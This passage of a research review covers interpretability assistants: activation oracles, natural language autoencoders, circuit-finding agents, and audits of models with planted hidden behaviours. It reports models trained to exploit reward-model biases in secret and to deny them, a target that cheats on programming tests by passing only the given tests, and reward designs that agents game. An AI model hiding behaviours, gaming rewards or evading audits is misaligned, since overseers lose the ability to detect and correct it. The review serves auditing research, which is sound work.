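| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tested |

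The scores for roles are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common role would score 44%. The descriptions are harder, and even the best models scored only about 0.6 on them. Many failures came from testing hypotheses rather than forming them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests more often left part of the claim untested.

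Gemini's result is the most worrying. It had the best descriptions and accounts of the task on the small models, but on Llama it described seven of ten components wrongly. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activation resembled the answer, even though removing the component made little difference. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the three models, but the result suggests that a high score on compiled circuits may not carry over to ordinary ones.

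Experiments seem to help more here than they did on the published circuits. Removing the testing stage lowered the accuracy of the task accounts by 10 points for Claude and 14 for Gemini, but only 3 for GPT-5.4. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model without their fixed procedure. It identified the whole task as often as HyVE did. In 15 cases it intervened on the model, in 12 it only observed activations, and in 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A correct account of the task therefore doesn't prove that an agent has examined the mechanism, and descriptions of single components are a better test.

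### Learning where to intervene

For some purposes, changing a behaviour precisely is enough, even if no one can describe every part of the mechanism. Mueller and colleagues also include a version of this task. When a model adds 17 and 25, part of its activation may store the fact that it has to carry a one. If so, replacing that part with the corresponding part from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

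The best method tested, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns directions in activation space for which such swaps have the predicted effect. For carrying in arithmetic, however, it matched the predicted answer only 65% of the time, even at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons across the benchmark.

DAS needs to know which token to act on, so researchers have to guess or try every token. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to choose. It reads a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the target's activations on two prompts. For "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it might choose the last token of "Vienna" and the token "Paris", along with a set of directions $R$ for the concept of a country. The target's activation $\bar h$ at the first token then changes to

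$$\bar h + R^{\top}(R\hat h - R\bar h)$$

where $\hat h$ is the activation at "Paris". This replaces only the part of the vector that lies along the chosen directions, and the target should now answer "France". The whole procedure is differentiable, so the network can learn from the target's final answer by ordinary gradient descent, without reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark that scores whether an intervention on the intended attribute changes the answer and whether an intervention on any other attribute leaves it unchanged. For example, swapping in Marie Curie's field of study should change the model's answer for Albert Einstein's field to chemistry, but swapping in her year of birth should leave it as physics. HyperDAS averaged 84.7% over the two scores on Llama-3-8B, compared with 76.0% for the previous best method, but used about 2.4 times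 as much computing power in training.

A network with this much freedom can also raise its score without locating anything. If it can see both the concept and the question, it can learn to intervene only when the two match, which produces the right answer in both kinds of test. The researchers therefore hide the relevant part of the question from it. They test the network only on one-to-one swaps, so they also penalise it for pairing one token of the second prompt with several tokens of the first. If the penalty is too strong, the network blends the activations of many tokens, which is closer to steering the target than to interpreting it.

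Some doubt remains even with these precautions. If a model stores a city's country at one token, one would expect to read and replace it there. But on three-token city names, the best version of HyperDAS usually reads from the last token and writes to the second-to-last. When Sun and colleagues made the network treat both prompts alike, its average fell to 76.9%, though most of the loss came from the data about verbs and it did slightly better on cities. Still, the training rewards whichever pair of locations produces the right effect, and the best place to change an answer may not be where the model normally keeps the information.

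### What an ablation reward pays for

RAVEL's two scores resemble the reward that Huang and colleagues had in mind for an assistant that ablates neurons to remove a behaviour without disturbing anything else. A simple way to write such a reward is

$$R = (b_0 - b_1) - \lambda\,(g_0 - g_1)$$

where $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the rates of the target behaviour before and after the ablation, $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the target model's accuracy on other tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the price of damage.

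Suppose two agents each propose a set of neurons to ablate. Ablating agent A's set leaves some of the behaviour but does almost no damage to the model's other abilities. Ablating agent B's set removes the behaviour entirely but halves the model's accuracy on everything else.

| | Target behaviour | Other accuracy | Reward with $\lambda = 1$ | Reward with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 → 0.20 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 | 0.60 − 0.005 = 0.595 |
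| Agent B | 0.80 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.35 | 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 | 0.80 − 0.175 = 0.625 |

The ranking flips at $\lambda = 0.20/0.34$, or about 0.59. Below that value, training would favour agents like B, which may have stopped the behaviour mainly by breaking the model. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on what people want the ablation for, so measuring the model can't determine it. Someone who wants to know which neurons produce the behaviour should probably set a fixed limit on the damage instead. With a limit of 0.02, B would earn nothing, however thoroughly it removed the behaviour.

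A limit still covers only the damage that the researchers measure. If the other tasks are all in English, the agent can ruin the model's French without being penalised. The reward also doesn't identify a mechanism. An agent that has to stop a model from refusing requests could ablate neurons that recognise harmful requests, or neurons that produce the words "I can't help with that". Both would lower the refusal rate, but an overseer would want to know which kind the agent had found.

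### What reinforcement learning has achieved so far

Khadka trained a small network, not a language model, on a reward of this kind. The network chooses attention heads in GPT-2 Small to ablate, and its reward is the damage to the task minus the damage to predictions on ordinary text. This amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 1, but the two kinds of damage are in different units, which Khadka acknowledges as a weakness. The network trained on IOI and on a simpler task of continuing repeated sequences. With 50 choices per attempt, it found heads about as damaging as the single most damaging head in the model.

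But GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, so anyone can find the most damaging one with 144 ablations, and the agent used 200,000 in training. A more interesting test is whether what it learned helps on a new task, here completing the documentation of a Python function. Without a label for the task, the agent's best choice averaged 1.47 on the reward, hardly better than random choice (1.40) and well below the best head (2.18). It reached 2.10 when Khadka let it test five candidates before each choice, but this allows up to 250 ablations, more than it would take to test every head, and the random baseline apparently didn't get to test candidates. The agent did match the best head when Khadka labelled the new task as repeated sequences, but it did worse than random when the label was IOI.

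The agent also never chose a name mover. Ablating one name mover lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only about 5%, because backup heads take over its job. One of the best-known name movers ranks 138th of the 144 heads by reward. Khadka concludes that the method finds a circuit's bottlenecks, not the heads that most visibly perform its task. To find the name movers, an agent would have to ablate several heads together. There are 487,344 ways to choose three of the 144 heads, so a trained agent could be much more useful here than in a search for a single head. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) addresses the same difficulty with a circuit discovery method that accounts for interactions between components.

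Khadka also trained an agent to prune edges until only a faithful circuit remains. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent found circuits for seven new ones, and the circuits included most of the components that people had identified by hand. A gradient method had already narrowed the 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. The agent's circuits were at least as faithful as circuits of the same size made from the highest-scoring candidates on nine of ten behaviours, so it had learned something beyond the scores it was given.

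The agent still did much worse than ACDC on circuit size. Its IOI circuit had 1,123 edges, against 211 for ACDC's, though the agent's circuit was somewhat more faithful. The agent needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, while ACDC averaged around 8,300. But training the agent took about 600,000 runs, so it would have to analyse roughly a hundred behaviours before it saved any computation. Khadka claims only that a system can learn circuit discovery, and the results support this.

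There is much less evidence about language models trained by reinforcement learning to do this kind of research. *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?* describes Circuit Detective, a hackathon project that one person built in under 48 hours, so its numbers are weak evidence. The agent, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, can rank the attention heads of a toy transformer, ablate them, and submit one as the head that matters.

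The project's failures are its most useful results. Reinforcement learning alone failed at first because the agent almost never submitted an answer, so there was nothing to reward. After a little supervised training on example investigations, the agent submitted the right head 79% of the time, but the right head was always the same one, and the agent rarely ablated anything. The developer then gave full credit only if the agent had ablated the head before submitting it. Because a correct answer without an ablation still received a little credit, the agent kept submitting the right head (83% of the time) and never ablated it first. With a harsher penalty, the agent ablated heads in 96% of its attempts but submitted an answer in only 2%.

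The final agent succeeded 98% of the time, but supervised training had already brought it to 95%. The environment also helped a great deal, since it identified the head to submit once the agent had ablated all the candidates. When the important head varied at random, the agent never learned to ablate and submit in the right order. It solved no cases on the real IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. The best circuit explainers so far are general-purpose models with good tools, the arrangement that Steinhardt's proposal was meant to replace.

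## Correct answers that say little about the internals

In four of the tests on compiled circuits, Claude Code worked out the circuit's function from a few example inputs and outputs, without loading the model. This contradicts the second premise of the argument from competence, that doing well on an interpretability task requires information about the target's internals.

An assistant that reads activations can answer correctly without finding the answer in them. Suppose the target reads a sentence about the United States, and researchers ask the assistant which currency the country uses. The assistant receives only the activations and answers "the dollar". It may have found the dollar in the activations, or it may have found only the words "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training. Researchers call it *text inversion* when the assistant recovers the input text from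 the activations and answers from that text.

### The same questions without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, looked at six kinds of question that earlier papers had used to show that activation reading works, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. They tested two methods on two 8-billion-parameter models. The first method was a decoder trained on the LatentQA data. The second, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into a copy of the target model that has had no further training. The text-only baseline was the same model, also with no further training, reading the original text followed by the question.

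| Average over six tasks | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The scoring favoured the activation readers. An answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens, which penalised the wordier baseline, and Patchscopes got one attempt for each layer of the copy. On Llama, the decoder beat the baseline at naming an athlete's sport (84% to 76%) but lost at naming the country a food comes from (45% to 58%).

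These results show that the questions can be answered without activations, but they don't show that the decoder was recovering the text. To test whether it could have been, the researchers trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary Llama. This two-step method also averaged 64%. A decoder that only recovered the text and answered from it could therefore have scored as well as the real one.

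### Facts that only the target knows

A better test uses questions whose answers are in neither the text nor the assistant's memory. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, then gave them prompts about these people and asked the decoder for details such as each person's country and favourite food. The decoder had no access to the biographies.

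When the traits fit stereotypes about the names, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. After the researchers shuffled the traits among the people, these scores fell to 3% and 2%. When they invented both the people and the traits, every method scored zero. The decoder was probably guessing from the names, because its answers about the shuffled people fit the original, stereotyped traits better than the traits the target had learned.

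The researchers also reversed the setup by teaching the decoder about invented people the target knew nothing about. A faithful decoder would have found no facts to report, but this one reported the traits it had learned in its own training 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the trait. Each trait had at most ten possible values, so chance could explain the lower figures but almost certainly not the 45%.

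Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the test, using shuffled traits and activation oracles trained on more varied data. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% for a fully trained oracle, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. They attribute some of the failures to the target models' brittle knowledge. These fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes/no questions.

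Their more convincing evidence comes from 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a different secret word without ever saying it. Given activations from prompts that don't mention the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, so neither its training nor the prompts could have revealed which word belonged to which copy. Text inversion therefore can't explain the result, though 21% is low accuracy for an auditing tool.

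On one of their other secret-keeping tests, prompting the target directly worked better than using the oracle. This matters when choosing a tool, but it isn't evidence against the second premise, because a model that reveals its own secret is also using its internals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), give a different reply. They point out that their verbalizer sometimes quotes the input but can't simply copy out all of it, because its explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and many of the texts are longer. They also speculate that a verbalizer given only one activation is less able to add its own inferences than a model reading the whole conversation. That seems plausible, but a model can infer the dollar from an activation that contains only "United States".

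### What a margin over the text is worth

If an assistant answers 80% of the questions correctly and the text-only baseline gets 78% right, at most two percentage points of the assistant's score are evidence that it reads the internals. It may also have used the activations to answer the other questions, but the score isn't enough to tell.

How good the evidence is also depends on whether the two systems fail on the same questions. Here are two ways to get the same scores on 1,000 questions:

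| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 780 | 700 |
| Only the assistant right | 20 | 100 |
| Only the baseline right | 0 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 200 | 120 |

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues use McNemar's test for such comparisons. If $b$ is the number of questions that only the assistant gets right and $c$ the number that only the baseline gets right, the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

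If the two systems are equally good, values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time. Case 1 gives 20, so the small advantage is almost certainly real. Case 2 gives about 2.2, which is weak evidence that the assistant is better. Readers can't tell these cases apart if researchers publish only the two averages.

A weak baseline exaggerates the margin. For example, Huang and colleagues compared their decoder with Llama on the attack prompts, which often confuse Llama. A more capable reader might have named the harmful action from the text alone.

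The fairest baseline is trained on the same questions as the assistant, with text in place of activations. Li, Guo and colleagues came close to this when they retrained their patching assistants without the pasted vector. Qwen lost only about four points when predicting itself. But this baseline was a copy of the target, so it could simulate the target's answer. Researchers also need to train an unrelated model on the text to find out what any reader could infer from it.

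Researchers also have to decide how much text the baseline model sees. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle why Qwen3-32B was about to reconsider a step in its reasoning, at points where the preceding text didn't make this obvious. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, which fell to about 5% after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. In another comparison, a model that saw only the few words the activations came from got none of 181 cases right, while one that also saw the user's question got 51. The oracle did better than both, but its margin depends heavily on which one it is compared with.

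Bauer and colleagues think that such tests often give the oracle too few activations. On a similar task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's average grade rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one. Qwen3-8B got a lower grade when it answered from the full text, but it hadn't had the oracle's training, so some of the difference may come from practice at answering such questions.

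### Taking away or changing the activations

Researchers can also leave the assistant unchanged and omit the activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with questions about topics that Qwen censors, such as the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. It started as a copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts, and its training seems to have made it less likely to withhold them. Its answers therefore couldn't show what Qwen was withholding.

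Another option is to shuffle the activations, so that the assistant receives activations from a different input. If its score stays the same, it must be answering from the question alone. If its score falls, it may still be relying on text inversion, because the shuffled activations encode the other input's text.

An untrained target is a better control for answers that depend only on the text. A network with random weights still preserves a lot of information about its input, which is why Heap and colleagues could get good descriptions of features from random networks. Researchers could train one assistant on a real target's activations and another on a random network's activations for the same texts. Questions that both assistants answer equally well are probably about the text.

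The most direct control keeps the text fixed and varies what the target does with it. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and the other missing information needed to solve it, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They collected 54 neutral phrases from the target's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", and compared the target's activations on those phrases after each version. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

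The oracle may have done badly because the activations on those few words didn't contain the information. A probe trained on the same activations could have settled this. The researchers also changed an earlier step in the target's reasoning to give it a different reason to say "Wait". In one case, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and they replaced an algebraic check with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but "units digit" appeared just before the words it was reading. All its correct updates across the 15 edited cases repeated a nearby keyword in this way.

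Oracles have passed other tests of this kind. When the same team pushed the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, its output barely changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a model reading only the output did not. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses vectors that no text produced. It combines activations from the words of an analogy (such as "man is to king as woman is to…") and checks whether an NLA names the missing word. To rule out simple association, it also counts only the cases where the NLA never names that word when given the third word alone. The NLAs still named the missing word, but at later positions in the prompt this held only for the largest model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, and the smaller models relied partly on the third word.

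Even a comparison between targets can mislead if each verbalizer shares its target's training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers in training. Its training data included a fictitious Oxford study about these biases. With an NLA, the agent could find the cause of the misbehaviour without access to the training data, and some explanations named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it could have named the study without reading it from the activations. An auditor may not care where the information came from. Researchers could test whether it came from the activations by giving the same verbalizer activations from an unaltered Haiku and counting how often it still mentions the study.

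### When removing a part changes nothing

Suppose an assistant passes all these controls and correctly predicts what each intervention does. It could still be wrong about the mechanism. Consider a model with two parts, A and B, that answers "yes" if either is active:

$$y = A \lor B$$

When parts A and B are both active and each can produce the "yes" alone, removing either one changes nothing. An assistant that thinks neither part is in use would correctly predict both results. Tests of circuits have the same problem. Keeping only A or only B preserves the answer, so each one-part circuit gets a perfect faithfulness score on this input. A messier example occurs in GPT-2, where backup heads take over when researchers ablate a name mover head.

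If either of two parts, A and B, can produce the answer alone, removing both together exposes the redundancy. Researchers can also remove the parts in every possible order and credit whichever removal changes the answer. A gets the credit in one order and B in the other, so each scores one half, which seems right. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra part, so trying them all is already impossible with GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Testing other inputs takes less compute. If only A is active on one of them, removing it changes the answer. This doesn't help if A and B are always active together in the researchers' data.

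Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. When they started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several fit, and one algorithm could fit in several places. All these explanations passed the standard tests.

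The paper itself replies that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for engineers, but accepting it means abandoning part of the second premise. If two incompatible accounts of a network pass the same check, passing it doesn't require knowing which one is right. Anyone who wants a single account can require it to meet several criteria at once.

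Some of the ambiguity comes from looking for one circuit when the network uses several. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. They propose first grouping examples by which connections seem to matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since similar scores don't prove two examples share a mechanism.

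### Interventions that create a new path

An intervention can also have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens when researchers patch a direction in activation space instead of a whole activation. A network with three hidden units is enough to show it. The network copies its input $x$ to its output:

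$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit contains $x$, but the output ignores it. The second has a strong effect on the output but is always zero. Only the third does the work. Now take a run with input $x'$ and patch the direction that points equally along the first two units. This gives

$$h = \left(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad y = (x'-x) + x = x'$$

With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the patch sets the hidden units to 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 5. This transfers the answer perfectly without changing the third unit. The patch uses information in the first unit, which normally doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is always inactive in normal use. The researchers found similar directions in language models, both when completing a sentence with the right name and when recalling facts.

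Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would find sensible, and they attributed the examples in language models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method and present a case where it succeeded, in which earlier work on the circuit had shown where to look. Researchers don't have that guidance for a mechanism nobody has studied, and a reward based only on the final answer would be the same for the real path and the artificial one.

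The problem gets worse as the search becomes more flexible. To test whether a network implements some algorithm, researchers map the algorithm's variables onto the network's activations and check whether swapping a variable has the predicted effect. Most such work allows only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if any map is allowed. In one experiment, they matched a language model with random weights to an algorithm for choosing the right name, and the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time, although the model couldn't do the task.

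The usual defence is to restrict the maps and test them on new inputs. The proof does not cover distributed alignment search, for example, because that method learns linear directions. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. This is a concern for anyone who trains an assistant end to end, because a language model that turns activations into answers is a very flexible map. Running the whole procedure on a random target takes little compute and helps check how much of the result comes from the map.

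### Where to look and where to act

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating where a model stores a fact gave no insight into which layer would be best to edit to change it. They located facts with causal tracing, which corrupts the activations on a subject's name with noise, restores them one place at a time, and measures how much of the correct answer returns. They then edited the weights of different layers to replace the fact. The tracing results were somewhat informative for one variant of the editing task, but even there, knowing which layer had been edited predicted success much better.

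An edit in one layer can override a fact that another layer supplies, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. A related explanation from Makelov and colleagues is that some weight edits work through the same kind of artificial path as their misleading patches.

Later work suggests that the kind of localisation matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that look for components important to the output with an analysis of which components look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in a different format, and further training was less able to restore the old fact. So knowing the mechanism can help with editing, but the benefit shows up more in these harder tests than in whether the edit works at first.

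A successful edit to a model's internals is weak evidence of where a behaviour comes from. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, optimised edits to a model's internal representations at randomly chosen places and found that these could change its behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. An assistant rewarded for finding an edit that works could therefore earn a high reward without finding where the behaviour comes from.

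### A weaker second premise

The second premise is false as the general claim that Huang and colleagues made, since a model reading only the text can match a trained decoder on tasks that researchers had used as evidence of activation reading. A weaker version is defensible:

*If an assistant beats an equally trained text-only reader on questions whose answers differ between targets reading the same text, and its own memory can't supply the answers, then it has used information about the target's internals.*

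The secret words in the 20 copies of Gemma come close to meeting this condition, although the published comparison was with other interpretability methods, not a trained text-only reader. The concepts that Huang and colleagues planted while their target read the message "Hi." also come close, because the text was the same every time. Questions about currencies and constellations don't meet it. If we count only what the assistant reads from activations, patching predictions meet it only for the few points that the pasted vector adds.

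The weaker premise also supports fewer conclusions about what the assistant has learned. An assistant can name a secret word correctly without knowing how the target chooses its hints. It can also predict the result of every single-component ablation in the "A or B" model and still be wrong about how the model works. To claim that the assistant knows the mechanism, researchers would need tests whose expected results differ between the rival explanations, such as removing A and B together.

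In training, the choice of questions matters at least as much as their number. A question that a text-only reader can already answer does little to train the assistant to use the activations. Researchers can run that reader first and keep the questions it gets wrong, or write questions that can't be answered from the text alone, as Bauer and colleagues did for their oracles. Both take more work than collecting web text, so the training data that is easiest to collect may also teach the assistant least about the target.

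## Whether the training carries over to questions that cannot be checked

People who audit a model want to know why it refused a request, whether it suspects it is being tested, or what it is concealing. Nobody has an answer key for these questions. The assistants described so far learned from questions that do have one, such as which words come next in a text or what instructions a model received. They are useful for auditing only if this training *transfers*, meaning it also improves their answers to questions without an answer key.

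Transfer can involve new inputs, new types of question or new target models. For example, an assistant trained to report a model's tone might have to report it in an unfamiliar conversation, answer a question about a secret instead, or work on a version of the model that has had further training. A real audit usually involves all three at once. Every held-out test gives some evidence about new inputs, so most of the doubt is about new types of question and new target models.

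Researchers can't directly measure whether the training carries over to questions that can't be checked, but they can test it indirectly. They can plant a secret in a model and see whether the assistant finds it. They can change a situation so that the true answer should change, and see whether the assistant's answer changes too. They can also look for independent evidence for a particular claim.

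### New questions and new targets

*Activation Oracles* answer new questions fairly well when these resemble the training questions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B scored 92.5% at identifying a text's language, 85.3% on news topics and 84.1% on singular and plural (guessing would score 50%). It had not been trained on any of these tasks, but they are all simple text classifications, which are very different from questions like "why did the model refuse?"

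Some ability clearly transfers to unfamiliar tasks, but it seems fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers from their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the LatentQA questions, then tested them on unfamiliar tasks, such as working out whether the target had given an answer out of ethical concern. The verbalizers did better than a copy of the target that had only been fine-tuned. But a model pretrained with less compute, by reproducing the text before an activation, often did about as well. After two or three million examples of this pretraining, the model responded to one test by attempting to reproduce the text instead of answering the question. Simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. In one case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

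The evidence on new targets is better. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on original models, then applied them to fine-tuned versions with secrets or other planted problems. According to Anthropic's summary, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tests. In one test, the target had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and the oracle received the difference between the target's activations and the original model's. However, a fine-tuned version probably keeps most of the original's activation space, so these results provide little evidence about targets with a different architecture.

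Wrong answers are less of a problem if auditors can recognise them. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per case and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. Accepted answers were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases had one. An auditor would get a correct answer in about 18% of cases and no answer in most of the rest. As with recurring claims in NLA explanations, answers may also agree only because the model repeats the same mistake.

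### Vague answers

People who have tried oracles on realistic questions report that the oracles are hard to use. Jakkli and colleagues asked one about Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 77 points, and a judge model rated 49.4% of its answers as vague or generic. Such answers are hard to refute and give an auditor little information. The oracle did better on multiple-choice questions about why the target was changing course, getting 66% right compared with 47% for a model that saw only the same few words. But with only 15 questions, that is a difference of about three answers.

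Bauer and colleagues think better training can fix part of this problem. Their new training method more than doubled the score for specific answers, from 0.076 to 0.205 on a scale where 0 is chance, but the score is still low.

They also blame some of the bad results on the oracle's bias towards answering "no". That bias explains their own flattery test well but doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured ranking, and the oracle ranked a case of flattery above an ordinary case only 60% of the time, even with the whole response available. That estimate is very uncertain, though, because it comes from just 20 prompts.

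Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, especially about models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. They concede that in many settings one can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

### A planted motive

Auditing takes more than one good question, so researchers also test whether these tools help with a whole investigation. The target in the main NLA experiment was the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier, which had been trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models and had learned to exploit 47 of them in secret. For example, it added chocolate to recipes.

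The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to find the motive behind the target's habits, which was that the target knew these habits exploited errors in reward models. Without the target's training data, an agent with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

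In a typical successful case, the agent got the target to show one of its habits, ran the NLA over the response, and found an explanation that connected the habit to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the concept that connected the habits. However, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

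This is an improvement on a hard task, but the agent still failed in more than five-sixths of its attempts. It also had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model might not have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The verbalizer may also have already had information about the invented documents.

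The NLA raised the success rate when agents could search all of the training data. These agents tended to look in the later training data, where they expected to find the cause of misbehaviour. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, because a single altered model can't show how well a tool works in general. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times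 with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the target model's internals. It used another model to write many text fragments, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. A version that had the agent request these continuations one at a time did no better than ordinary chat, so much of the benefit came from automating the search for useful prompts.

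Activation oracles were among the best of the tools that use a model's internals, and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They worked very well in some cases. For one model opposed to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and 1 of 16 with ordinary chat. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that don't use internals.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Among models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. This is discouraging, because auditors most need to look inside a model when it is good at hiding things.

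Good evidence doesn't always lead an agent to the right conclusion, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In two thirds of their runs, agents given a text completion tool didn't use it. Other tools distracted them. Steering a target towards honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Agents also failed to turn clues into hypotheses. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. An SAE surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

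None of these examples involves an oracle, but oracles may have similar problems. The benchmark also made little use of oracles' main advantage. The researchers took activations from 50 fixed prompts and asked the oracle the same default question five times at each token, so the agent couldn't ask follow-up questions. An interactive oracle might do better, but it might also give an agent more opportunities to pursue a confabulation.

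### Planted flaws and natural ones

The planted flaws in all these experiments may not resemble those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find. In their experiments, the success rate also depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

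Researchers have good reason to use planted flaws, because they need to know the right answer, but this doesn't justify assuming that success rates will carry over to natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which ones most closely resemble future systems. Natural flaws might be easier to find in some cases, because nobody has trained the model to deny them.

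Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 provides evidence about a flaw that arose naturally. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, Russian appeared in the NLA's explanations even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked five such conversations, each with a different language, and found that the right language appeared repeatedly in the explanations while other languages rarely did.

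This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such data. The case is impressive because the NLA's answer to an uncheckable question, what the model believed about the user, led to a checkable prediction. But it is a single success that the researchers chose to report, and we don't know how many other leads from the NLA failed.

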